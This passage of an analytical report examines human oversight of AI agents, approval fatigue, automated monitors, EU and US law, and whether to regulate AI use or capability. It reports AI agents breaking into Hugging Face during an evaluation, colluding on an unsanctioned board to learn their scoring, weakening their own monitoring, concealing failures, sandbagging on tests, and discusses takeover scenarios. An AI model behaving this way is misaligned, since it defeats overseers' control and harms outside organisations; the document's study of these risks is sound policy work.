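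Investigators also need people to question. An assessor can tell them that the screen never showed the paydays, or that she raised the problem in March and her supervisor told her to keep going. The software's log might record neither. Her account still needs checking. The Tempe driver told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not.

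People will give such accounts only if doing so is reasonably safe. Dekker's *Just culture* distinguishes between freedom from blame and freedom from accountability, and argues that some forms of accountability do more for safety than others. An assessor who has to explain what happened is accountable even if nobody punishes her for an honest mistake. If she could lose her job over her explanation, she has good reason to say as little as possible, and the office may not learn about the fault before it affects next month's claims.

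Hardoon would call much of this a comfort. In his view, having a named person to blame feels cleaner, but safety depends on whether an organisation can observe and control how decisions are made. He is right that a name prevents no errors by itself, and presenting an accountable person to the public as a safeguard against errors would be wrong. But having someone to question is worthwhile for other reasons, and it costs far less than having someone approve 10,000 claims a month.

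The assessor can explain what she saw and why she approved the refusal, but not why the office gave her three minutes to review it or bought software that couldn't handle four-weekly pay. If the law requires only one person to be named, it should be the manager who made those choices.

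## Supervising AI agents that act faster than people can check

So far the welfare office's system has proposed one decision per claim, and an assessor could see what she was approving. To settle the cleaner's claim, an AI agent might instead open her file, look up her tax record, email her employer, write a short program to add up her wages, change an entry in the database and send her a letter. It chooses these steps itself and can take them in under a minute. Only the letter looks like a decision, but an error in the program may cause a wrongful refusal, and the email may tell her employer something private.

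### Why approving every step fails

The assessor could approve each action before the agent takes it. If the agent takes 500 actions a day and she spends 30 seconds on each, this takes more than half her working day:

500 × 30 seconds = 15,000 seconds, or 4 hours 10 minutes

With a second agent, she would need more than eight hours.

Even with unlimited time to check each action, an assessor could miss a violation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie somewhere else. An agent may be allowed to read a cleaner's medical record and to email her employer, but not to repeat the record's contents in the email. To notice this, the assessor has to remember the first step when she approves the second, perhaps 200 requests later. The full log of the agent's work includes its reasoning, the programs it ran and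 its messages to other agents, and it grows faster than she can read.

Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent's overseer is usually also its user. Unlike a control-room operator, whose job is to watch the plant, the user wants a task finished, so every action she stops to question delays her own work.

Many approval requests also leave out information users need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave them too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but permits whatever the script contains. The study can't show how often requests protected someone's files, because people rarely report damage they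 avoided.

### What people do when an agent asks permission

Most of the figures on approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which until August 2026 asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, the decline in attention when someone has to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent by August.

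A high approval rate is not enough to show that people are reviewing carelessly, since most requests deserve approval. Anthropic therefore had a research company pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. A separate AI model that automatically reviews each action blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

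The testers added almost nothing to the automated check. The check alone blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have stopped only 6 more.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people. The drop could reflect fatigue, but the testers who clicked through requests fastest may also have been the most likely to reach 50.

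The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers may check more carefully when their database is at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in an agent that interrupts its customers less. But even if real users caught three times as many of the dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

If the decline is due to fatigue, reviewers could catch more if they were asked less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of a tiring reviewer, not an experiment on people. Anthropic's figures allow a rough version of the calculation. Suppose 5 of an agent's 500 daily actions are dangerous and spread evenly through the day. A reviewer who checks all 500 would catch about 0.3 of the dangerous ones on average. If software sent her only 40 actions, including 4 of the dangerous ones, she would catch about 0.7 in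 20 minutes of work, though she would still miss most of them.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a simulation in which people did much better. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through an imaginary day of travel and email. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these. They saw few requests, all in plain language, and more than a third deserved refusal, whereas Claude Code's users face technical commands that are nearly always harmless. The two studies set different tasks, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

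People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring.

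That is plausible, but users mostly interrupt for reasons other than safety. In 32 per cent of interruptions, they supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The rise in interruptions therefore shows that people are steering their agents, but it doesn't show that they catch dangerous actions now that they no longer approve each one.

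Developers' own accounts are consistent with these figures. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48 per cent said they read them carefully, 34 per cent that they skimmed them and 21 per cent that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77 per cent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These are self-reports, and people probably overstate their diligence.

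*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in summer 2025. The developers rarely watched their agents work. They set limits beforehand, planned the task with the agent and reviewed the result. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Twelve of the 17 worked for one large technology company, and most gave their agents small tasks, which made live monitoring less necessary.

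By 2026 some developers were leaving agents to run for much longer. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers and added a stage called "Wait" to the classic account of supervision. While one agent worked, some developers instructed another agent, and one developer watched YouTube. They also studied 102 Reddit discussions, where developers described having one agent review another's plans.

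### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

In August 2026 Mitchell and colleagues argued that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision requires. They extend Bainbridge's ironies of automation into a feedback loop. Agents produce more than people can follow, so people approve work without checking it and lose the skill to check through lack of practice. Developers may then train new agents on those careless approvals, which would reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and so make the next agents harder to supervise.

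The evidence for these steps is uneven.

| Step | Evidence from agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People can't follow the work | Developers skim records and seldom watch live | Studies of operators who lost track of automated systems |
| They approve without checking | Approval rates, developers' accounts and the 1,053 testers | People who grew used to security warnings |
| They lose the skill to check | Students using coding agents understood the code less well | Deskilling studies, and weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a chatbot |
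| Training on their approvals makes agents harder to check | Agents sometimes conceal failures, but nobody has traced this to careless approvals | People preferred chatbots that flattered them |

The second step is well supported, partly by Anthropic's experiment. The fourth is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" loop. The third matters most for a deployer because lost skill, unlike fatigue, doesn't recover after a break. Salerno and colleagues cite the study of students, who finished their first tasks more successfully with an agent but understood the code less. Students are still learning, so the study can't show that experienced people lose skills they already have. Another study by Anthropic found that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it, so any such loss would have plenty of time to develop.

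Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies: making people think before they approve, choosing carefully what needs approval, measuring how well they review, training them, limiting their hours, and giving oversight to people with the expertise and incentives to do it well. Some of these remedies are specific to agents. A reviewer could see a finished piece of work as one batch of changes instead of fifty separate requests. Software could compare the agent's summary of its work with the log of what it did. The office could also ask the agent to summarise a deliberately deleted file, to check whether it reports that it can't.

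They have not tested these remedies together. One of them, having the reviewer record her own answer first, has performed poorly in recent experiments, and nobody could do it for 500 actions a day.

They also answer three objections. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that agents act, while search engines return something to read, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Anthropic's experienced users have adapted by approving less and steering more, but we don't know whether that makes them safer.

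Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they reply that reading an explanation takes the same attention that reviewers lose as they tire, and that no interface can make up for a long shift or a reviewer's lack of the right expertise.

Finally, some people expect oversight to become unnecessary once AI systems are well aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on the approval of tired people would produce agents that please them rather than do what they intend. This seems right, but an automated check can replace a person who approves commands if it does better than she does, even if it isn't perfectly aligned, and in Anthropic's experiment it easily did better. Mitchell and colleagues would keep human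 review and use machine checks for matters that need no judgment. Claude Code's check goes further and judges whether the user consented to an action.

### What could replace approval of every step

**Approving a plan.** The assessor decides the goal, the method and what the agent must not touch, then lets it work. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission requests, which suggests that people take plans more seriously than single requests, though plans may also give them more to disagree with. However, an agent may not follow its plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treated the plan as a faithful account of the agent's work, although one said that agents sometimes went off "on a tangent". A plan can also be too general to reveal a mistake. "Add up this month's wages" would look fine to an assessor, but the agent could follow it exactly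 and still count the cleaner's two payments as one month's pay.

**Asking only before irreversible or costly actions** leaves the assessor to decide the few steps that could do lasting harm. Anthropic's usage study estimated that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions were irreversible. At that rate, she would check 4 actions in 500, which would take 40 minutes if she spent ten minutes on each. An AI model made the estimate by looking at actions one at a time, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, so the office would need its own count. It would also have to decide what counts as irreversible, because an official can reverse a refusal letter the next day, but the letter may lead to an eviction that can't be reversed.

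*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms have converged on pausing before consequential actions. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, recommends requiring human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly auditing whether the oversight still works. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users preferred to check in at key milestones.

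Limiting permissions means deciding in advance what the agent may read, change, send or spend. These limits don't depend on a reviewer staying alert or even being present. But people are reluctant to set firm ones. Yan asked one group to set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions the agent asked about. Overall, the share of unwanted actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve each action. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. The "never" rules that people did set stopped all 31 of the actions they covered.

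People also loosen limits over time for convenience. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written standing permissions for commands, and many of these permissions were broad enough to allow almost anything. A manager or security engineer is therefore better placed than a hurried assessor to set the office's limits.

An automated monitor can check an agent's actions and refer some cases to a person. Claude Code has worked this way by default for most individual and small-team subscribers since August 2026. When the monitor blocks a risky action, the agent looks for another way. A person has to step in and decide only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or when the agent asks her directly. Her organisation decides what the monitor should block.

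In an earlier test, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. It missed 17 per cent of the actions in which an agent had actually gone too far, but the test included only 52 of these, so the true figure could be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of these misses, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

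Referral also relies on people, who may approve actions they should reject. In Yan's experiment, an automated reviewer referred all seven unwanted actions to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them. Agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring, a risk that *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also recognises. The office should therefore ensure that the agent cannot alter the monitor or its settings.

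When reviewing samples of finished work, the assessor decides whether it was acceptable and whether the agent's limits should change. She should sample whole tasks, because single actions can look harmless on their own, and read the log as well as the agent's summary. If she finds an error, the office can prevent it for later claimants, but the letter to the affected claimant has already gone out.

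The office could combine these approaches. It could require approval before the agent sends a refusal or contacts an employer, have a monitor check the agent's other actions, and have assessors recheck a sample of awards.

### How existing duties would apply

The EU's AI Act covers agents even though it doesn't define the term, according to ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a law firm's note on the Commission's guidance. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary. An agent that judges eligibility for benefits would be high-risk, so Article 14's human oversight duty would apply to it from December 2027. The best data on supervising agents come from coding, which the duty mostly doesn't cover because most coding agents would not be high-risk.

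*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that Article 14 assumes people can understand a system's behaviour as it happens, and can halt or reverse it. Neither may be possible with a fast agent. Requiring a person to approve every action wouldn't solve the problem, since *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this would satisfy the letter of the article "while defeating its purpose". *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight can be set up in advance instead and still be compatible with Article 14. If an office can't supervise an agent effectively by reacting to it, the developer would have to build in ways to limit it beforehand.

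Under laws about individual decisions, the test is instead whether a person was meaningfully involved in refusing a particular claimant. The table shows how both kinds of duty apply to the welfare office. Regulators have not yet settled most of these points.

| Replacement | Article 14 of the AI Act | GDPR Article 22, UK law and Colorado's act |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | Helps, if she can also stop the agent | Refusals probably count as automated, since nobody considered the claimant |
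| Asking before serious actions | Fits well | Enough if a refusal is on the list and she examines the evidence |
| Limiting permissions | Helps, but someone must still be able to intervene | Depends on whether the limits stop the agent refusing claims by itself |
| Monitor with referrals | Fits if overseers understand what the monitor misses | Refusals it lets through are automated, because a second AI system is not a person |
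| Reviewing samples | Too late to be enough alone | Refusals are automated unless a person reviewed them first |

Some rules do not allow anything to replace human confirmation. Under the AI Act, for example, two people must separately confirm a remote biometric match, even if someone has carefully approved the agent's plan.

Agents also make it harder to rebut Colorado's presumption, because doing so requires evidence that the reviewer looked beyond the system's output. If an agent collected the documents, summarised them and drafted the letter, nearly everything on the assessor's screen may be the system's output. The office would need to show her the original payslips, including any that the agent left out of its summary.

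## Judging whether rules on use can replace limits on capability

Even a well-designed rule requiring human review would not affect how powerful the next AI model is. Some people think governments should still regulate only how AI is used, while others think some systems would be too dangerous to build, however careful their users were.

### Why deployment might be the right place to intervene

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the fullest case for concentrating on use. They call AI "normal" because they think it may transform society as electricity did, slowly and through people's decisions. Factory owners gained little from electricity for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and their workers' jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, however fast the models improve.

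On this view, a model does little good or harm until someone builds a product with it and someone else uses that product. Companies, courts and regulators can intervene at either step. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, an AI agent that handles benefits claims can't make a payment without access to the benefits office's bank account, however capable it becomes.

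They accept that AI may keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but they want to prevent capable systems from gaining power, meaning the ability to change the world around them. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone could prevent this, so they put their hopes in alignment.

Factory workers used to do manual labour and now spend much of their time monitoring and programming machines. Narayanan and Kapoor predict a similar change in other jobs, with plenty of work for people in keeping AI under control. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, narrow permissions and reversible actions to human approval of every decision, which they expect to end in rubber-stamping or lose out to a less safe competitor. They also object to laws that divide decisions into automated and not automated, because such laws put the same burdens on an office with good audits and firm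 limits as on one with no oversight. Article 22 of the GDPR has roughly this fault.

Their argument against limiting capability is mostly practical. They reject what they call nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on releasing models for anyone to download. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and governments would have to watch more and more organisations as training gets cheaper. Restrictions would also leave everyone dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect thousands of products.

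They would rather build resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up their passwords, shows why. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the request comes from a marketer or a thief, but a mail filter can catch the message whoever wrote it.

Better algorithms are a serious problem for any fixed cap on training computation. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today could be matched by one trained within the cap in about three years and four months. Governments could extend that delay only if they kept lowering the cap or also slowed research on algorithms.

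### The investors' version

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, campaigns for a similar policy. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, points out that no single law governs how companies build computers, but a person who uses one to commit a crime is liable for it. a16z's *A guide to crafting a liability regime* calls regulating development "a bank shot". It argues that a state that wants less fraud should prosecute fraudsters instead of making everyone who builds a tool assess how someone might misuse it. Perault and two colleagues add, in a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and soon out of date.

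The firm invests in AI start-ups, and its guide stresses how much audits and assessments would cost them, which is a reason to check its claims. Its claim about definitions is fairly weak. Lawmakers who regulate use have had to define when an employer relies "primarily" on a score and when a recruiter's involvement is "meaningful", and a company can get around a loose definition by having someone sign off on the decision. A training run's FLOP count is only a rough guide to what the model can do, but it is at least a number. Use isn't obviously easier to police either, because only a small number of companies train the most powerful models, while many thousands of employers, insurers and public offices use them.

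Andreessen Horowitz is more convincing when it argues that rules on use target harms more directly. A rule against dismissing people based on a score alone addresses that harm directly, which a cap on training would not. But punishing harmful uses works only if someone can find the culprit and make them pay, so it is little help against an attack that does more damage than any company could repay. The firm seems to accept part of this. Its *A roadmap for federal AI legislation* starts with punishing harmful uses, but also calls for protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks and a national standard for transparency about models.

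### Harm before anyone deploys the system

Rules on deployment can't prevent harm that a system does while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

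No deployer had put these agents to work. A law on hiring, benefits or medical decisions would not have applied to them, and no assessor or recruiter could have stopped them.

Anthropic had this problem too. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One case happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed some of the records.

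Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, concede that they had given too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. But they deny that the break-in shows a need to limit capability. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented it, so the remedy is to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, fund research on better controls, and set standards for how the companies run themselves. They also find it somewhat reassuring that the agents were bad at hiding their tracks, and that the public learned of their behaviour while it was still far from causing serious harm.

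This is a good answer to the particular incident, since a properly isolated agent can't break into anything. But a rule about how a developer isolates its test systems governs the developer's own use of AI before any customer is involved, so "regulate use, not development" no longer describes the position. The rule also needs a trigger, because it would be absurd to make the developer of a CV-scoring tool take the same precautions as the developer of an agent that can break into servers. The obvious way to tell them apart is by what each system can do, so the rule still depends on a measure of capability, though as a trigger for precautions and not as a ban.

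Detection is reassuring only if future agents stay as clumsy as these. Despite that clumsiness, Anthropic's January case went unnoticed for about seven months.

### When review costs more than it saves

A company that pays people to check its AI has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Suppose two contractors bid to process the welfare office's 10,000 claims a month. One pays £12,500 for its staff to review every claim, and the other skips the review. If the reviewers correct 40 errors that would each have cost a claimant £400, they prevent £16,000 of harm, which is more than the review costs. But the savings go to claimants rather than to the contractor that paid for the review, so its rival can underbid it.

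Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this is an old problem with a known solution. Meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost. If the contractors had to pay for their errors, the careful one would be £3,500 a month cheaper to run. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, which had the strongest reputation for safety, pulled ahead, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise was set to close.

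As in the welfare office, liability would also lead organisations to remove reviewers who cost more than the errors they prevent. That seems right for ordinary errors, provided the £400 covers what a claimant loses.

The reply works less well where nobody can see the harm. When a car hits someone, everyone knows which company built it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the companies' algorithms have done and competition has made the companies behave worse. Similarly, rejected job applicants rarely learn that software was at fault. And no contractor can bear the full cost of a catastrophe, because it can't lose more than it owns.

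Competition between armies is even harder to regulate, because no court holds an army liable for the risks it takes when it removes a human check that slows it down. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their confidence about arms races doesn't apply to it.

### When the AI does better work than the reviewer

A reviewer improves the result only while the system makes enough mistakes that she can catch, and systems are improving fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company's newest model scored 41.3 per cent in November 2026.

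At first, a reviewer who rejected everything the best agent produced would have been wrong about one time in 40. A year later she would have been wrong about two times in five, so she would have had to examine each project. She would still have found many failures, because nearly three-fifths of the projects fell short. But if scores keep rising, a reviewer who rejects everything will eventually be rejecting mostly good work.

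Narayanan and Kapoor distrust benchmarks because the tasks that are easiest to measure tend to be the least like professional work. That criticism is fair for benchmarks built from exam questions, but much weaker for those built from projects that someone paid for. They argue more convincingly that people can move to a different role. An assessor who no longer improves on the system's decisions could still set its limits, investigate complaints and decide what counts as a good result. They also doubt that AI will far outperform people at many tasks, as it has at chess, because people can use AI too.

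Removing a reviewer who no longer improves the result may not matter for everyday mistakes. But the agency may also be relying on that reviewer to stop rare and much worse failures, such as an AI agent deleting its records or hiding what it is doing. A fall in the ordinary error rate gives the agency a reason to remove the person who might have noticed such a failure, but it is no evidence that these failures have become less likely.

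### When the reviewer can't follow the system, or it can persuade her

An overseer doesn't always have to be as good at a task as the system doing it. Mathematicians can check a proof that none of them could have found, and a client who doesn't know how to build a website can still see when it doesn't work. Other work can't be checked this way. If a system proposed a ten-year economic plan that no economist fully understood, people would learn whether it was good only by living through it.

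Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the right comparison is between AI and people assisted by AI. A simpler and more reliable system could watch a more capable one, and developers can inspect a model's internal workings in a way that is impossible with a human suspect. In their 2025 guide they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A year later they were only cautiously optimistic that control could keep pace with capability, provided that companies and governments invested in it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, rejects the idea that control is enough without alignment.

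Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI had beaten debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't quite refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out when discussing an earlier test.

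But the prediction wouldn't protect human oversight even if it were true. If a system persuades an assessor to approve a wrongful refusal, she isn't acting against her own interests, because she loses nothing and clears her queue sooner.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, worries about persuasion on a larger scale. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports his argument that a system working against human control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI or the government was the problem. The system's allies may also include the boss of the person supervising it, so giving that supervisor a stop button is not much protection.

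### METR's judgement and Christiano's warning

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that claim in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

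If that is right, it weakens the case for regulating use alone. People were safe in July 2026 mostly because of what the models couldn't do, and every company is trying to make its models more capable. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also suggests that safety depends on limited capability. The report's argument begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the limitations it lists include the possibility that capabilities change suddenly as models grow.

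In three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information that would help them do this.

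Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the chance of an actual takeover at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If the two figures cover about the same period, he thinks people would keep control of such a system roughly seven times in ten, at least for that year. Better oversight might improve those odds, but only a limit on capability would affect whether the system exists. Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen.

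Kapoor and Narayanan wrote before both warnings, but their essays contain answers to them. They would first dispute the numbers, because there is no record of AI takeovers from which to estimate the risk, as insurers do with millions of past car crashes, and experts' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could show this. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

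They would also expect problems to appear early. A company won't let a system run anything important until it has done well on less important work, and it won't keep using a robot that shoplifts when told to fetch paperclips quickly. In response to METR's finding, they could say that weak safeguards are a reason to invest in stronger ones while the models are still too limited to do great harm.

The criticism of the numbers is sound, and a legislator shouldn't treat 10 per cent as a measurement. But without good evidence, she has no basis for treating the risk as close to zero either. The asteroid comparison also assumes that someone can measure the risk. Astronomers could track the asteroid, but METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

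The argument about early trouble has a similar weakness, because it relies on systems behaving the same way on small tasks as on large ones. According to Gibbs, Christiano has observed that AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and think developers can detect it with AI's help. They may be right, but they also predicted in 2025 that agents that game a badly chosen goal would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The agents at Hugging Face, which were apparently trying to learn about their grades, were effective enough to break into a real company.

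The same events also give some support to the view that control can keep pace with capability. METR judged the risk to be low, and the break-in did not become a catastrophe.

### Combining the two kinds of rule

Most positions people hold combine rules on use with other measures. Even the treaty, the strictest proposal, would let people keep using existing models, and their use in hiring, benefits and medicine would still need rules.

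The most natural combination uses rules on use for ordinary harms and capability thresholds for catastrophic ones. Unlike a cap, a threshold lets a developer continue after its model crosses it, but only once the developer meets extra conditions, such as secure testing, outside review or protection against theft. Anthropic already sets itself such thresholds, including one for AI that automates AI research and one for AI that helps people develop new biological or chemical weapons. A law could make such thresholds binding and require developers to stop if they can't meet the conditions. The retailer's hiring tool would fall far below the thresholds and face only the rules on hiring.

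A limit on capability requires someone to decide whether a model has crossed it, and the developer has an interest in the answer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Setting the limit in FLOP would avoid such disputes but would miss a small model with a dangerous skill. Testing for the skill is more accurate, unless the model recognises the test and underperforms.

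In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan favored combining rules on use with liability and with standards for how AI companies govern themselves, which they see as a way to pace the frontier of AI development. Christiano's pause would last only until companies could secure their work, so it is compatible with any rules on use. They disagree less than their forecasts suggest, since both sides want developers to secure their systems better than they do now. They differ over whether research should wait until that happens.

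Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a compromise can be incoherent, because some measures against one danger increase another. Letting anyone download powerful models spreads power and helps defenders, but nobody can recall the models if they turn out to be dangerous. A legislator therefore has to choose between allowing a release and delaying it. Because she can end a delay later but can't undo a release, waiting is the better choice when a model might be capable of catastrophe, though it leaves the largest companies with less competition and defenders without the tool. Many other measures don't create this conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor would support early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection whichever forecast proves right.

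Several facts would help decide how much weight each kind of rule should carry.

| Question | Would favour relying on rules on use | Would favour limiting capability |
|---|---|---|
| How do developers learn that agents have broken their limits? | Early, through routine monitoring | Late, or from the damage |
| Why is the risk from a new model low? | Its developer's safeguards would hold even if the model worked against them | The model can't yet do serious harm |
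| What happens when AI does most AI research? | Progress still has to wait for chips, experiments and customers | Abilities grow faster than anyone can test them |
| Do companies keep controls that slow them down? | Yes, once they are liable for the harm | Only until a rival drops them |
| Can governments enforce a limit? | No, because small groups can soon match the largest models | Yes, because powerful models still need facilities that inspectors can find |

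The question about AI research may matter most. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong about everything if AI learns to improve itself, although they think bottlenecks outside the technology would still slow it down. Outsiders can't easily find out how close AI is to improving itself. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators unusual access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A legislature that wanted to use such evidence to choose between these policies would first need its own experts to have a legal right to see it.
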